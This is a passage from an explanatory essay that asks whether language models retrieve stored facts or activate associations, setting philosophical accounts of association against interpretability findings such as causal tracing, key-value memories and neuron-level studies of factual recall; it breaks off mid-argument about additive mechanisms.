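# Do language models retrieve stored facts, or does the input activate associations?

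## What is the difference between retrieving a fact and activating an association?

Large language models are neural networks trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Given only the words "The capital of France is", a model will assign a high probability to "Paris". Since no document in the prompt supplies the answer, the information must come from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. Researchers call information that a model can use from its parameters alone "parametric knowledge".

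People disagree about how to describe the step from the prompt to "Paris". It could be the lookup of a fact, or the triggering of a learned association, like the one that makes a person think of pepper on hearing "salt". A third view is that the model contains no such fact and is only disposed to give the answer. The vocabulary of association is much older than language models. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*, John Locke introduced the name "association of ideas" in 1700, and association dominated theories of mind in the English-speaking world from the early eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth.

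### One prompt, three accounts

A fact such as "Paris is the capital of France" has a subject (France), a relation (capital of) and an attribute (Paris). On the retrieval account, the model holds many such facts as separable items, and the prompt works as a query that selects one of them. The query has to include both the subject and the relation, since France also has a currency, a president and a national anthem. The account requires that a query can select one fact without bringing up all the rest, but it doesn't require that each fact be stored in its own location.

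On the retrieval account, a language model stores facts rather than ready-made replies. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a device that does store replies. "Blockhead" holds intelligent conversations by searching a database of all possible exchanges for a matching reply. Millière and Buckner (2026) point out in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that language models are not literally Blockheads. They memorize some training text word for word, but their capacity for doing so is limited, and they produce text that their training data do not contain. A defender of retrieval can accept all of this, because a model could express the same stored fact in many different sentences.

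In the associative account, the relation has no special role. Each part of the input activates whatever training linked it with, and the output is whatever ends up most active. "France" activates "Paris", but also "wine", "French" and "Napoleon"; "capital" activates "city", "London", "Paris" and "investment". "Paris" ends up most active because both words activate it. The model doesn't search for the city that stands in the capital-of relation to France. It produces the right answer because, in ordinary text, that answer is usually the one most strongly associated with the words in the input.

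On the dispositional account, a model does not hold facts as items. It has a latent potential to produce certain outputs under certain cues, much as a wine glass has the potential to shatter. Goldstein and Levinstein observe in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that nearly every theory of belief and desire explains these states by some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act. A dispositional account of what a model knows keeps only the dispositions. The interpretationist approach that Millière and Buckner describe comes close to this. It holds that coherent and seemingly rational behaviour is enough to justify ascribing beliefs to a model, without first examining its mechanism. The ascription does not require inner items, though the approach does not rule them out.

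An older argument by Thomas Brown, a Scottish philosopher whose lectures appeared in 1820, supports the same conclusion. Brown was an associationist, but he denied that any link lies behind a sequence of ideas. He thought that explaining the sequence by a link was circular, because the link is only the sequence under another name. The dispositionalist makes the same complaint about stored facts, that "the model has stored that Paris is the capital of France" adds nothing to "the model answers 'Paris' when asked". Brown could not look inside a head to check, but experimenters can look inside a neural network, which considerably weakens the charge of circularity.

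The dispositional account's positive claim, that a model is disposed to answer when suitably cued, is also true of nearly everything, including pocket calculators, filing clerks and parrots. The account is distinctive because it denies that anything inside the model corresponds to the fact. Language models sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded, and Millière and Buckner report this instability as a challenge to the idea that models have stable, belief-like states. The dispositionalist can accept the instability, but then has to say which cues count and whether a model that answers correctly under three wordings out of five knows the fact.

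### What an association leaves out

Thomas Hobbes described a train of association before the term existed. During a conversation about the English civil war, somebody asked what a Roman penny was worth. The question seemed absurd until Hobbes traced the thoughts that led to it, each of which caused the next without being an argument for it. The war brought to mind the handing over of the king to his enemies, which brought to mind the handing over of Christ, which brought to mind the thirty pence paid for it.

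*Associationist Theories of Thought*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that two mental states X and Y form an associative structure if, other things being equal, activating either one brings about the other with no other psychological state in between. A thinker might instead hold an unconscious rule that Y should become active whenever X does. The result would look the same from outside, but it would not be an association, because the rule would come between X and Y.

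An association also makes no claim about anything. Someone who associates green with toucans tends to think of one when they think of the other, which is a fact about the order of events in that person's mind. The thought that a certain toucan is green is about the bird, and it can be false. It has a propositional structure, meaning that it ascribes something to something. The pair France/Paris fits "Paris is the capital of France", "Paris is the largest city in France" and "Paris is smaller than France" equally well, so something has to supply the relation to get from the pair to any one of these.

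Critics of associationism since Kant have raised this point as the problem of predication. If all a thinker has is an idea of birds that reliably leads to the idea of flying, it is unclear what would make it true that the thinker has ever thought that birds fly. The order of ideas raises the same problem. "Audrey wronged Max" and "Max wronged Audrey" contain the same three ideas, but the two thoughts have very different consequences for Audrey.

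Associationists can answer the objection that their account cannot tell a country's capital from its currency, because an association can involve a combination of stimuli. Robert Rescorla, a psychologist who studied conditioning, concluded in 1988 that his animals had formed a representation of a compound stimulus and associated that with the outcome, rather than simply linking each element to the outcome. By analogy, a language model could link "Paris" to the compound capital-of-France, and much more weakly to "France" alone. But the compound then works very much like an address, so the associative account begins to resemble the retrieval account.

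The symmetry in the definition holds only when other things are equal, which is rare. People who always hear "salt and pepper" go from salt to pepper more readily than from pepper to salt. Competing associations also matter. If someone associates toucans only with green, but also associates green with grass, tea, moss and Ireland, "toucan" will bring "green" to mind faster than "green" will bring "toucan". Similarly, "Paris" might activate "France" more strongly than "France" activates "Paris", because a country has many other associations.

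Associations also have a characteristic way of changing. They don't respond to reasons, so a person offered $50,000 to stop connecting salt with pepper would still connect them. Associationists since Pavlov have recommended more conditioning instead. In extinction, one repeatedly presents the first member of the pair without the second. If the association is with a pleasant or unpleasant feeling, one can also pair the first member with the opposite feeling. Psychologists still dispute whether extinction breaks the old bond or leaves it in place under newer and stronger ones, and fears that had apparently gone sometimes return. When someone alters a fact in a language model, it is similarly uncertain whether the old link is gone or something else now outweighs it.

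### Spreading activation, and a confusing name

Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus's 1975 spreading-activation theory is the psychological theory closest to the associative account of "Paris". It is one of a family of models that represent memory for facts as a network of concepts. When a concept becomes active, activation spreads along its links to neighbouring concepts. Once a concept's activation reaches a critical level, the person can use or report the information. Activation below that level still makes later retrieval easier.

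Psychologists can map a person's network of associations by timing how quickly they recognize words. In a lexical decision task, a participant sees a string of letters and judges whether it is a word. If the participant has just read "mouse" and now recognizes "cursor" and "rodent" faster than "toaster", the experimenter infers that "mouse" is linked to both. The experimenter builds the map by repeating this with many pairs of words. Not every pair of related concepts appears on the map. For example, horse and zebra may have no direct association even though they are similar, while doctor and nurse may have one.

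The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes spreading activation, in this literature, as a theory of how retrieval happens. "Retrieval" there covers any process that gets information out of memory. In the retrieval account of language models, the word has a narrower sense, in which a query selects the item asked for. Often a link in an associative network represents only a tendency to pass activation on, but sometimes the theorist labels the link with a relation, and then the network contains something much closer to a proposition. If a link marked "capital of" connects "France" to "Paris", and the question makes activation follow only links with that label, the network is a retrieval system in the narrower sense, whatever its author calls it.

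In machine learning, an "associative memory" is a store addressed by content. Given a key, even an imperfect one, it returns the value that goes with that key. A matrix can serve as such a store. Despite its name, an associative memory belongs with the retrieval account, because its purpose is to return the item that a given key selects. Evidence that part of a language model works as an associative memory is therefore evidence for retrieval, though readers who come to the papers from psychology can easily mistake it for evidence for the associative account.

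### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. At each position, it computes the probability of every possible next token given the tokens so far, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁).

A language model computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are temporary values that the network computes while processing a particular prompt. If a model stores the capital of France before anyone asks, the fact is in the weights, and whatever the question triggers appears in the activations.

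Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds to it. Leaving out some technical details, and writing x for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Attention heads copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, giving more weight to some positions than to others. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The model makes its prediction at the last position, which in this prompt is the word "is". Anything that depends on "France" must therefore reach that position through attention.

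Researchers study what a model's activations contain by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict some property from those activations. The best-known example involves a transformer trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. As Goldstein and Levinstein recount, Li and colleagues (2023) trained probes to classify each of the sixty-four squares as black, white or blank from the transformer's activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

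The probe could read the board even if the model did not use it. The activations might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules of Othello during its own training and computed the position from those moves. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe can also detect the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements.

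Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information found in its activations. An experimenter changes, blocks or replaces an internal activation and measures the effect on the output. When Li and colleagues edited the activations to flip a square on the Othello board, the model's predicted moves changed to match the new position. For factual prompts, a common method is activation patching, which Millière and Buckner explain using the example of the French capital. The experimenter runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". The experimenter then runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activation with the value saved from the France run. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information that matters to the answer.

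A result like this shows where the information is, but not whether the model looks it up or activates an association. A strong association between France and Paris would restore "Paris" just as well as a successful lookup would. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to vary the relation while keeping the subject fixed, or find another case where the two accounts imply different results.

### Learning by association, working by something else

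A quick argument for the associative account is that language models learn from which words occur together, so what they have learned must be associations. In an unpublished draft, *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) accepts much of the premise but rejects the conclusion.

Rothschild bases his case for the premise on how training works. The procedure gives the model a stretch of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the actual next token, and uses gradient descent to shift the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Much the same procedure trains systems that recognize images, generate pictures and play board games. Associationists had always hoped to find one gradual learning mechanism that works in every domain, and Rothschild thinks deep learning supports them to a modest but real extent. Error also drives learning in the model of conditioning that Rescorla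 and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972, in which an animal learns in proportion to the gap between what it expected and what happened. So even in the associationist tradition, two things occurring together is not enough to link them. For example, a rat that has already learned that a light predicts a shock will learn nothing about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the shock is no longer a surprise.

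Rothschild then separates two phases that the quick argument treats as one. He regards training, which is slow, as largely associationist. The finished network processes new prompts quickly, and he writes that what training produces "is not itself associationist". He adds that attention heads, like the built-in constraints of image-recognition networks, give learning a structure that no classical associationist envisaged, so the error-driven mechanism is only part of the design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that in people, too, associative learning can produce something other than an association. A child whose father always makes dinner on coming home may end up merely linking the two events, or may form the propositionally structured belief that if the father is home, dinner will come soon.

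This refutes the quick argument, but it does not explain how a model completes "The capital of France is". Rothschild supports the second half of his claim by arguing that models that work through a problem step by step behave more like reasoners than like conditioned animals. He does not examine the models' internal mechanisms, but other researchers have done so in small networks. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that Wu and colleagues trained to follow chains of variable assignments in simple programs. Early in training, it relied on shallow shortcuts tied to particular contents. Later, it developed a general mechanism that tracked the chain whatever the variables and values. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar progression in a network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. It first memorized examples, then gradually learned to place the numbers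 on a circle and add them there.

Both cases show that error-driven training can produce something other than a mass of associations, but both involve tasks that have a rule to find, and capitals have none. Nothing about the word "France" leads to "Paris", so the model has to learn the pairing as an arbitrary one. The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes computations that are content-specific from those that are not. A content-specific computation depends on what its inputs are about, as when a model continues "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". A computation that is not content-specific, such as the inference from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", runs the same way for every A and B. Recall of a capital must be content-specific somewhere. The retrieval account adds that the procedure for reading out a fact is general, the same for France as for Peru, while on the associative account the whole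 transition depends on particular links.

Some philosophers doubt that the contrast is worth keeping. Their doubts arose in the study of animal minds, where researchers habitually ask whether a behaviour is "associative" or "cognitive" and treat association as the default because it seems simpler. Cameron Buckner has proposed that associative models describe a lower, neural level, while Mike Dacey has proposed that they describe a higher, more abstract one. On either proposal, an associative model and a cognitive model can both be true of the same process. This idea suits neural networks well, since a network of weighted connections can implement a classical, rule-following computer. It makes the choice of name less important, but plainer questions, such as whether changing the relation changes the answer, can be settled whatever we call the process.

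### Six tests

Most of the predictions in the table below leave a defender some room to adjust the account if they fail. The associative account's riskiest prediction concerns irrelevant context. If every part of the input spreads activation, a preceding sentence about Lyon must change the probability of "Paris", and a defender can dispute only the size of the change. The account's prediction about sensitivity to the relation is firm if it allows only links between individual concepts, but flexible if it also allows compounds such as capital-of-France.

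The claim that a model retrieves stored facts depends on whether those facts can be changed separately. Overlap in storage could explain one edit that disturbs unrelated facts, but if no method ever avoided this, there would be no point in describing the model as storing separate items. Whether recall works in both directions is a much weaker test. A printed telephone directory is clearly a retrieval device, yet it is nearly useless for finding a name from a number. The "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails on "B is A", therefore counts against simple two-way links but doesn't refute retrieval. A failure to chain facts is also indecisive, because a model might store both facts but lack a mechanism for using the first result in a second query.

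The dispositional account's one firm claim is that a model holds nothing beyond what some cue would bring out. If interventions showed that a model was using a fact that no prompt had ever elicited, that would count heavily against the account, although a defender could always answer that nobody had yet found the right prompt. The account is compatible with any result on most of the other tests, so it is hard to refute, and a successful prediction lends it little support.

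| Test | Retrieval account | Associative account | Dispositional account | Firm or adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to the relation: replace "capital" with "currency" | The answer changes to the attribute asked for | Strong associates of France intrude, whatever the relation | Each wording is a separate cue; no general expectation | Firm for retrieval and for bare links; adjustable if compounds can have links |
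| Editing one fact alone | Possible in principle; paraphrases follow and other facts stay put | The change spreads to whatever shares the link, and the old link may survive | There is no item to edit; one can only retrain responses to cues | Separability is firm for retrieval; the amount of spillover is adjustable for all |
| Direction: from Paris back to France | Depends on how the store is indexed | Works both ways, other things being equal | Two cues, two independent dispositions | Adjustable for retrieval and association |
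| Chaining: the currency of the country whose capital is Paris | The result of one query can serve as the subject of the next | Activation passes through France but loses track of the relations | No expectation for combinations absent from training | Adjustable for all |
| Irrelevant context: a sentence about Lyon before the question | Little effect, unless it disturbs the query | Shifts the answer towards whatever the added words activate | Any part of the text may belong to the cue | Firm for association; adjustable for retrieval |
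| Facts held but not produced | Possible: the item exists and the query fails | Possible: the link is too weak to win | Impossible, unless some other cue would elicit the fact | Firm for the dispositional account, with an escape through untried prompts |

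## What happens inside a model when it completes a fact?

In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", the subject is the Colosseum, the relation is being located in a country, and the attribute is Italy. The model makes its prediction at the last position, the word "of", whose vector starts out as only the vector for a common preposition.

Word order matters, because attention brings in information only from earlier positions. When the model computes its vector for "Colosseum", the word "country" has no effect on it. The vector is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for the country, the city or the century. If anything picks out the country from the other things linked with the Colosseum, it has to do so further along. (In "The capital of France is", the relation comes first, so the vector for "France" could already depend on it.)

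Researchers worked out most of this process between 2021 and 2024, using models such as GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which are far smaller than today's. Their results are dated, but newer work still builds on them.

### Key-value memories

An MLP consists of many small units called neurons. In 2021 Mor Geva, Roei Schuster and colleagues proposed a way to read them in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, "feed-forward layer" being another name for an MLP. Each neuron has a key, a vector k that determines which inputs activate it, and a value, a vector v that the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. For an input vector x, the whole MLP computes

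MLP(x) = f(x · k₁)v₁ + f(x · k₂)v₂ + … + f(x · kₙ)vₙ

The product x · k is large when the input points in a similar direction to the key. In the simplest case, the function f keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a neuron whose key does not match the input adds nothing. If a neuron's key matches the vector for "Colosseum" and its value points towards "Rome", the neuron stores a link between the two.

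Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested this reading on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For a sample of keys, they collected the training passages that activated each key most strongly and had people look for patterns in them. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, the pattern was more often a shared topic, such as television shows. The values in the upper layers also tended to favour the words that came next in those passages.

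This formula adds up the values of every neuron whose key matches the input to some degree, whereas a dictionary returns one entry. A typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of the examples, the layer's top-scoring word was not the top-scoring word of any single neuron in it. The paper that called MLPs memories therefore already reported that they blend their contents rather than look them up one at a time.

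### Causal tracing

The formula describes what any MLP can do, but not which MLPs matter for a particular fact. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced a method for finding out, called causal tracing, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It is a form of activation patching that uses noise instead of a second prompt, and it takes three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Colosseum is in the country of" as usual, and the experimenter saves every activation.
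2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the vectors for "Colosseum" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, and the probability of "Italy" falls.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter adds the same noise but puts back one saved activation, at one position in one layer. The later layers then compute with that activation as they normally would.

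The "indirect effect" of the restored activation is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Suppose the probability of "Italy" is 60 per cent in the clean run, 5 per cent in the corrupted run and 20 per cent in the restored run. The indirect effect is then 15 percentage points. The experimenter repeats the restored run for each position and layer, and averages the results over many facts. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, applied the method to newer models, with noise three times the standard deviation of the subjects' vectors.

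Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts through the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. When they restored only an MLP's output at that token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Late layers at the prompt's last position also mattered, as expected, since the answer must be there by the end. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject while the model processes the subject's last token, and they used this conclusion to edit facts by making a small change to a single MLP.

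An effect of this kind shows that a restored vector carries enough information to bring the answer back, but not that the fact was stored there. The noise had removed the identity of the subject, so the vector might only have restored the information that the prompt was about the Colosseum, and later layers could have supplied the rest. By 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues had added another reason for doubt by showing that editing weights far from the places found by tracing could also change a fact.

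### From the subject to the last word

That discrepancy led Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to trace how information moved through the model. Information about the subject can reach the last position only through attention, so they blocked attention between the two positions by setting its scores to minus infinity, which makes the weights zero. They then measured how far the probability of the answer fell. They blocked several neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, to make it harder for the information to cross in an adjacent layer.

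The experiment used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, so it doesn't show how false answers arise. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent. Information from the relation mattered in earlier layers than information from the subject, whichever came first in the sentence.

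Based on this and several further experiments, Geva and colleagues described recall as a three-step process. The model first builds up information about the subject at the subject's last token. The relation then reaches the last position of the prompt. Finally, attention heads there take the attribute from the subject.

They studied the first step by converting the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of words, as if it were already the model's final output. For "Iron Man", the highest-ranked words in GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand", "Bangkok" and "Buddhist". Bangkok is more likely to appear in a set of associations with a South-East Asian leader than in a file of facts about Sukarno.

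To measure this build-up, Geva and colleagues gathered Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject, removed common words, and counted how many of the fifty highest-ranked words appeared in the remaining text. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. They called this share the "attributes rate", but a word counts towards it if it occurs near the subject's name, whether or not it states a fact about the subject. Both the retrieval account and the associative account would predict this rise.

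Very little of this information was in the initial vectors for a subject's tokens, whose average gave an attributes rate of 4.1 per cent in GPT-2 and 11.5 per cent in GPT-J. The early MLPs added most of the rest. When Geva and colleagues switched off ten consecutive early MLPs at the subject's last token in GPT-2, the attributes rate in layer 40 fell by about 88 per cent. Switching off attention there reduced it by less than 30 per cent. These results agree with the key-value reading, although they suggest that much of the information is added in lower layers than Meng and colleagues had proposed.

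For the last step, the researchers looked at what each attention layer added to the final position. They counted an "extraction event" whenever the word that addition favoured most was the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2, attention layers produced at least one such event for 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for the MLPs. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention layers' rate to 30.2 per cent. Feeding the attention layers early versions of the subject's vector, from before the MLPs had added much to it, cut the extraction rate by up to half.

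Their strongest evidence for selection is the answer's rank just before extraction. When the vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens was ranked using the subject's vector, the right attribute stood on average at about number 1,000. After the attention layer, it stood first. If the model simply passed on the subject's strongest associate, the answer would already have been near the top. The relation had reached the last position by the time the answer rose in rank, so it is natural to think of the relation as a query.

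The three steps are a simplification, because attention heads store some of the links between subjects and attributes themselves, rather than only reading out facts held in the MLPs. Geva and colleagues found these links by examining the weights of individual heads. In GPT-2, 30.2 per cent of the extraction events involved a head whose weights linked one of the subject's tokens to the right answer, and in GPT-J, 39.3 per cent did. The links in GPT-2 were spread over 150 heads, some of which held hundreds.

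### Adding up the answer

An extraction event is defined for a whole attention layer, which adds together the outputs of many heads. The event could come from one head that selects the right answer, or from several that each contribute something less specific. Telling which requires examining the heads separately.

This is possible because each component adds its own update to the residual stream. After the last layer, as Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains, the model turns the total into a score, called a logit, for every word. A higher logit means a higher probability. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the conversion to logits works on each update separately, so a researcher can calculate how much any component added to the logit for "Italy".

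In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda studied how language models complete factual prompts, mainly using Pythia 2.8B. They found that some attention heads respond to the subject and raise the scores of many of its attributes, whichever relation the prompt asks about. Other heads respond to the relation and raise the scores of many possible answers, such as the names of countries, regardless of the subject. Some heads, which they called mixed heads, respond to both. MLPs at the last position also contribute, mostly by raising the scores of words of the right kind. These contributions add together, and the right answer gets the highest total score because several of them raise it at once.

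The table below uses invented numbers to show how much each of four components contributes to the logits of three possible answers.

| Component | Responds to | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | "Colosseum" | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Head B | "country" | 3 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Head C | both | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MLP | "country" | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | | 9 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

"Italy" gets the highest total score because every component scores it fairly high, although none scores it highest. Heads A and C give their highest scores to "Rome", which is more closely connected with the Colosseum, while head B and the MLP give theirs to "France", which is presumably the more common country name in the training text. If these were the only three words in the vocabulary, "Italy" would have a probability of about 86 per cent, and the other two would have about 7 per cent each.

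Removing head A leaves "France" ahead of "Italy" by 6.5 to 6, and removing head B instead leaves "Rome" ahead by the same margin. Neither head stored or retrieved the fact, though an experimenter who saw the answer change might conclude that it had. Removing only head C or only the MLP would leave the answer as "Italy", although both contribute to it. Removing a component therefore shows how much the total depends on it, but not what it contains.

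A sum can also change with the relation. If the prompt contained "city" instead of "country", the components that respond to "country" would no longer raise the scores of countries, and others would raise the scores of cities. These components and head A would both raise the score of "Rome", making it the highest. The last section used a change of relation to distinguish retrieval from bare links between individual concepts. The additive mechanism passes that test here without looking anything up, because it only has to find the word that belongs with both the subject and the kind of answer requested.

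Real models may well contain components that favour the right answer on their own. The example omits them to show that a model can answer correctly without them.

### The athletes in Pythia

The additive picture describes what arrives at the last position, but not how the early MLPs supply information about the subject. In a December 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain this. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using about 1,500 athletes who played baseball, basketball or American football.

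Athletes are a good choice for studying how models recall facts because their names usually take up more than one token, and neither the first name nor the surname is enough to identify the sport. Many people are called Michael or Jordan, but "Michael Jordan" should lead to basketball. The model has to combine the tokens before it can recall the sport, and it can't derive the sport from the name by a rule.

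The team narrowed down where this happens. The first two layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. The MLPs in roughly the next five layers add the sport, and from that point a simple linear classifier could extract it from the vector. Later attention heads move it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues had found much the same route by other means.

They then tried and failed to explain how the MLPs in those five layers turn a name into a sport. The layers contain about 50,000 neurons, and the computation was spread over many of them. The simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect a particular combination of first name and surname and add the sport directly. The evidence went against this, and the team found no other neuron-by-neuron explanation. They did find a few neurons with a recognizable role, including one that responded to baseball players, but these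 fell well short of explaining the whole computation.

Nanda and colleagues suggested that the task itself might explain the failure. When a network adds two numbers, its intermediate steps can mean something, because the problem has parts. The pairing of a name with a sport is arbitrary, so the steps between them need not mean anything. A network could turn each name into an arbitrary but distinct pattern, then map each pattern to a sport. If so, the retrieval account would be right that these layers take in a name and produce the correct sport, though nobody had found separate stored items inside them.

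### Newer models

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia have similar designs, so the pattern they share might have been specific to that design. Choe and colleagues therefore examined 17 models. They report four in detail: GPT-2 XL, a LLaMA model, a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each model, they used 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly.

In GPT-2 and LLaMA, causal tracing gave the familiar result that restoring early MLPs at the subject's last token did the most to recover the answer. In Qwen and DeepSeek, restoring early attention layers did more than restoring early MLPs. The DeepSeek model is a version of Qwen trained further on the output of a larger DeepSeek model, so these two results are about one architecture.

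A second test did not confirm this. Choe and colleagues restored a state as before, but kept the output of one kind of component corrupted, which should have prevented any recovery that depended on that component. This greatly reduced the recovery when applied to the early MLPs of GPT-2 and LLaMA, but made little difference when applied to the early attention layers of Qwen and DeepSeek, even at the layer where the effect of attention was most concentrated. They concluded that the test had failed to suppress attention properly, and ran a third test that set the outputs of attention or MLPs to zero over five consecutive layers. This time early attention did matter more in Qwen and DeepSeek.

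Causal tracing measures the probability of the right answer, but the third test counts how many of the model's fifty highest-ranked words are close in meaning to words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This count is a version of the attributes rate and covers only the first step of recall. Early attention also brings together the tokens of a name. If Qwen relies on early attention for this more heavily than GPT-2 does, cutting it off would leave the later layers without a clear subject, and the count would fall even if the MLPs stored the facts. Choe and colleagues have good evidence that the early stages of recall differ between architectures, but much weaker evidence that Qwen keeps its facts in attention layers.

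The other recent development is that several groups went back to interpreting individual neurons in 2026. Many researchers had given up on this after failures like the one with athletes and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to describe a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a description in terms of MLP neurons needs no more units than one in terms of these learned features. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in a recent Qwen model each time it ran, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also report that most neurons have one role that matters far more than any other.

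Meng and colleagues first traced facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, could interpret only 1.7 per cent of those neurons in 2023. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. Neel Nanda is more doubtful. He thinks researchers may be able to make sense of some of what a neuron does, but that it is hard to guarantee the picture is complete.

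The work that deals most directly with facts is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026), which addressed three reasons for thinking that individual neurons cannot be understood. One reason was that facts seem to be spread across many neurons, for which Shone and Dunlap cited the work on athletes and *Summing Up the Facts*. Earlier researchers had mostly described a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what it adds to the output, and tested their descriptions by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

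Shone and Dunlap confirmed that facts are spread out, since they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and the model recalled the fact through several paths that a person could interpret. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Nanda and colleagues had worried that the steps between a name and a sport might mean nothing. If Shone and Dunlap's results hold more widely, that worry was too pessimistic, at least for many kinds of fact.

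A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both when the prompt is about the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. An automatically generated description of the inputs that activate this neuron did not mention John.

The example also shows how the key-value interpretation has to change for newer models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) still describes a neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation. But in many current models, that activation is the product of two numbers computed from the input, one of which acts as a gate. The product can be negative even when the gate is open, and the neuron then adds its vector in reverse. The neuron in the example produces "John" this way. No single key determines when it is active, although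 its value is still one fixed vector.

If "the fourth Gospel was written by John" were a separate item, we would not expect it to share a part with a fact about passwords. The arrangement looks more like the network of concepts in spreading-activation theory, where many links can lead to the same concept. A defender of retrieval can fairly reply that two records in a database may also share an entry, and that the retrieval account never required each fact to have its own location. So we cannot decide between the accounts by looking at the neurons alone.

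### What each account can claim

The sequence of steps a model follows to complete a fact supports the retrieval account. The model first gathers information about the subject, the relation reaches the last position separately, and attention heads bring the attribute there only after both steps. Blocking one stage damages the answer in a predictable way, and the same stages occur for very different subjects. The right attribute also rises in rank from about 1,000th to first, which is hard to explain if the model simply outputs the subject's strongest associate.

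The best evidence for the associative account is the information that travels along that route. The vector for Sukarno activates Bangkok as well as Jakarta. Some attention heads respond to the subject regardless of the question, others respond to the question regardless of the subject, and the model's answer comes from the sum of their outputs. This is close to the associative account's original claim that "France" and "capital" both activate "Paris", but the relation ("capital") plays a larger part than that account first gave it, because it raises the scores of a whole class of suitable answers.

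These experiments give little support to the dispositional account. They revealed no single item in the model that is the fact about the Colosseum, which is consistent with the account. But according to the account, nothing in the model corresponds to the fact at all, and that is difficult to reconcile with the result that restoring one vector at the right place and layer recovers much of the answer.

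There is a limit to what simple addition can do, and it gives the retrieval account a further argument. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and died in the United States. Mildred Harnack, a member of the German resistance, was born in the United States and died in Germany. Suppose that a model chooses between the two countries by adding a contribution from the person to a contribution from the relation. Write E and H for how far Einstein and Harnack favour Germany over the United States, and B and D for how far "born in" and "died in" do so. The four right answers require:

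- Einstein, born: E + B > 0
- Einstein, died: E + D < 0
- Harnack, born: H + B < 0
- Harnack, died: H + D > 0

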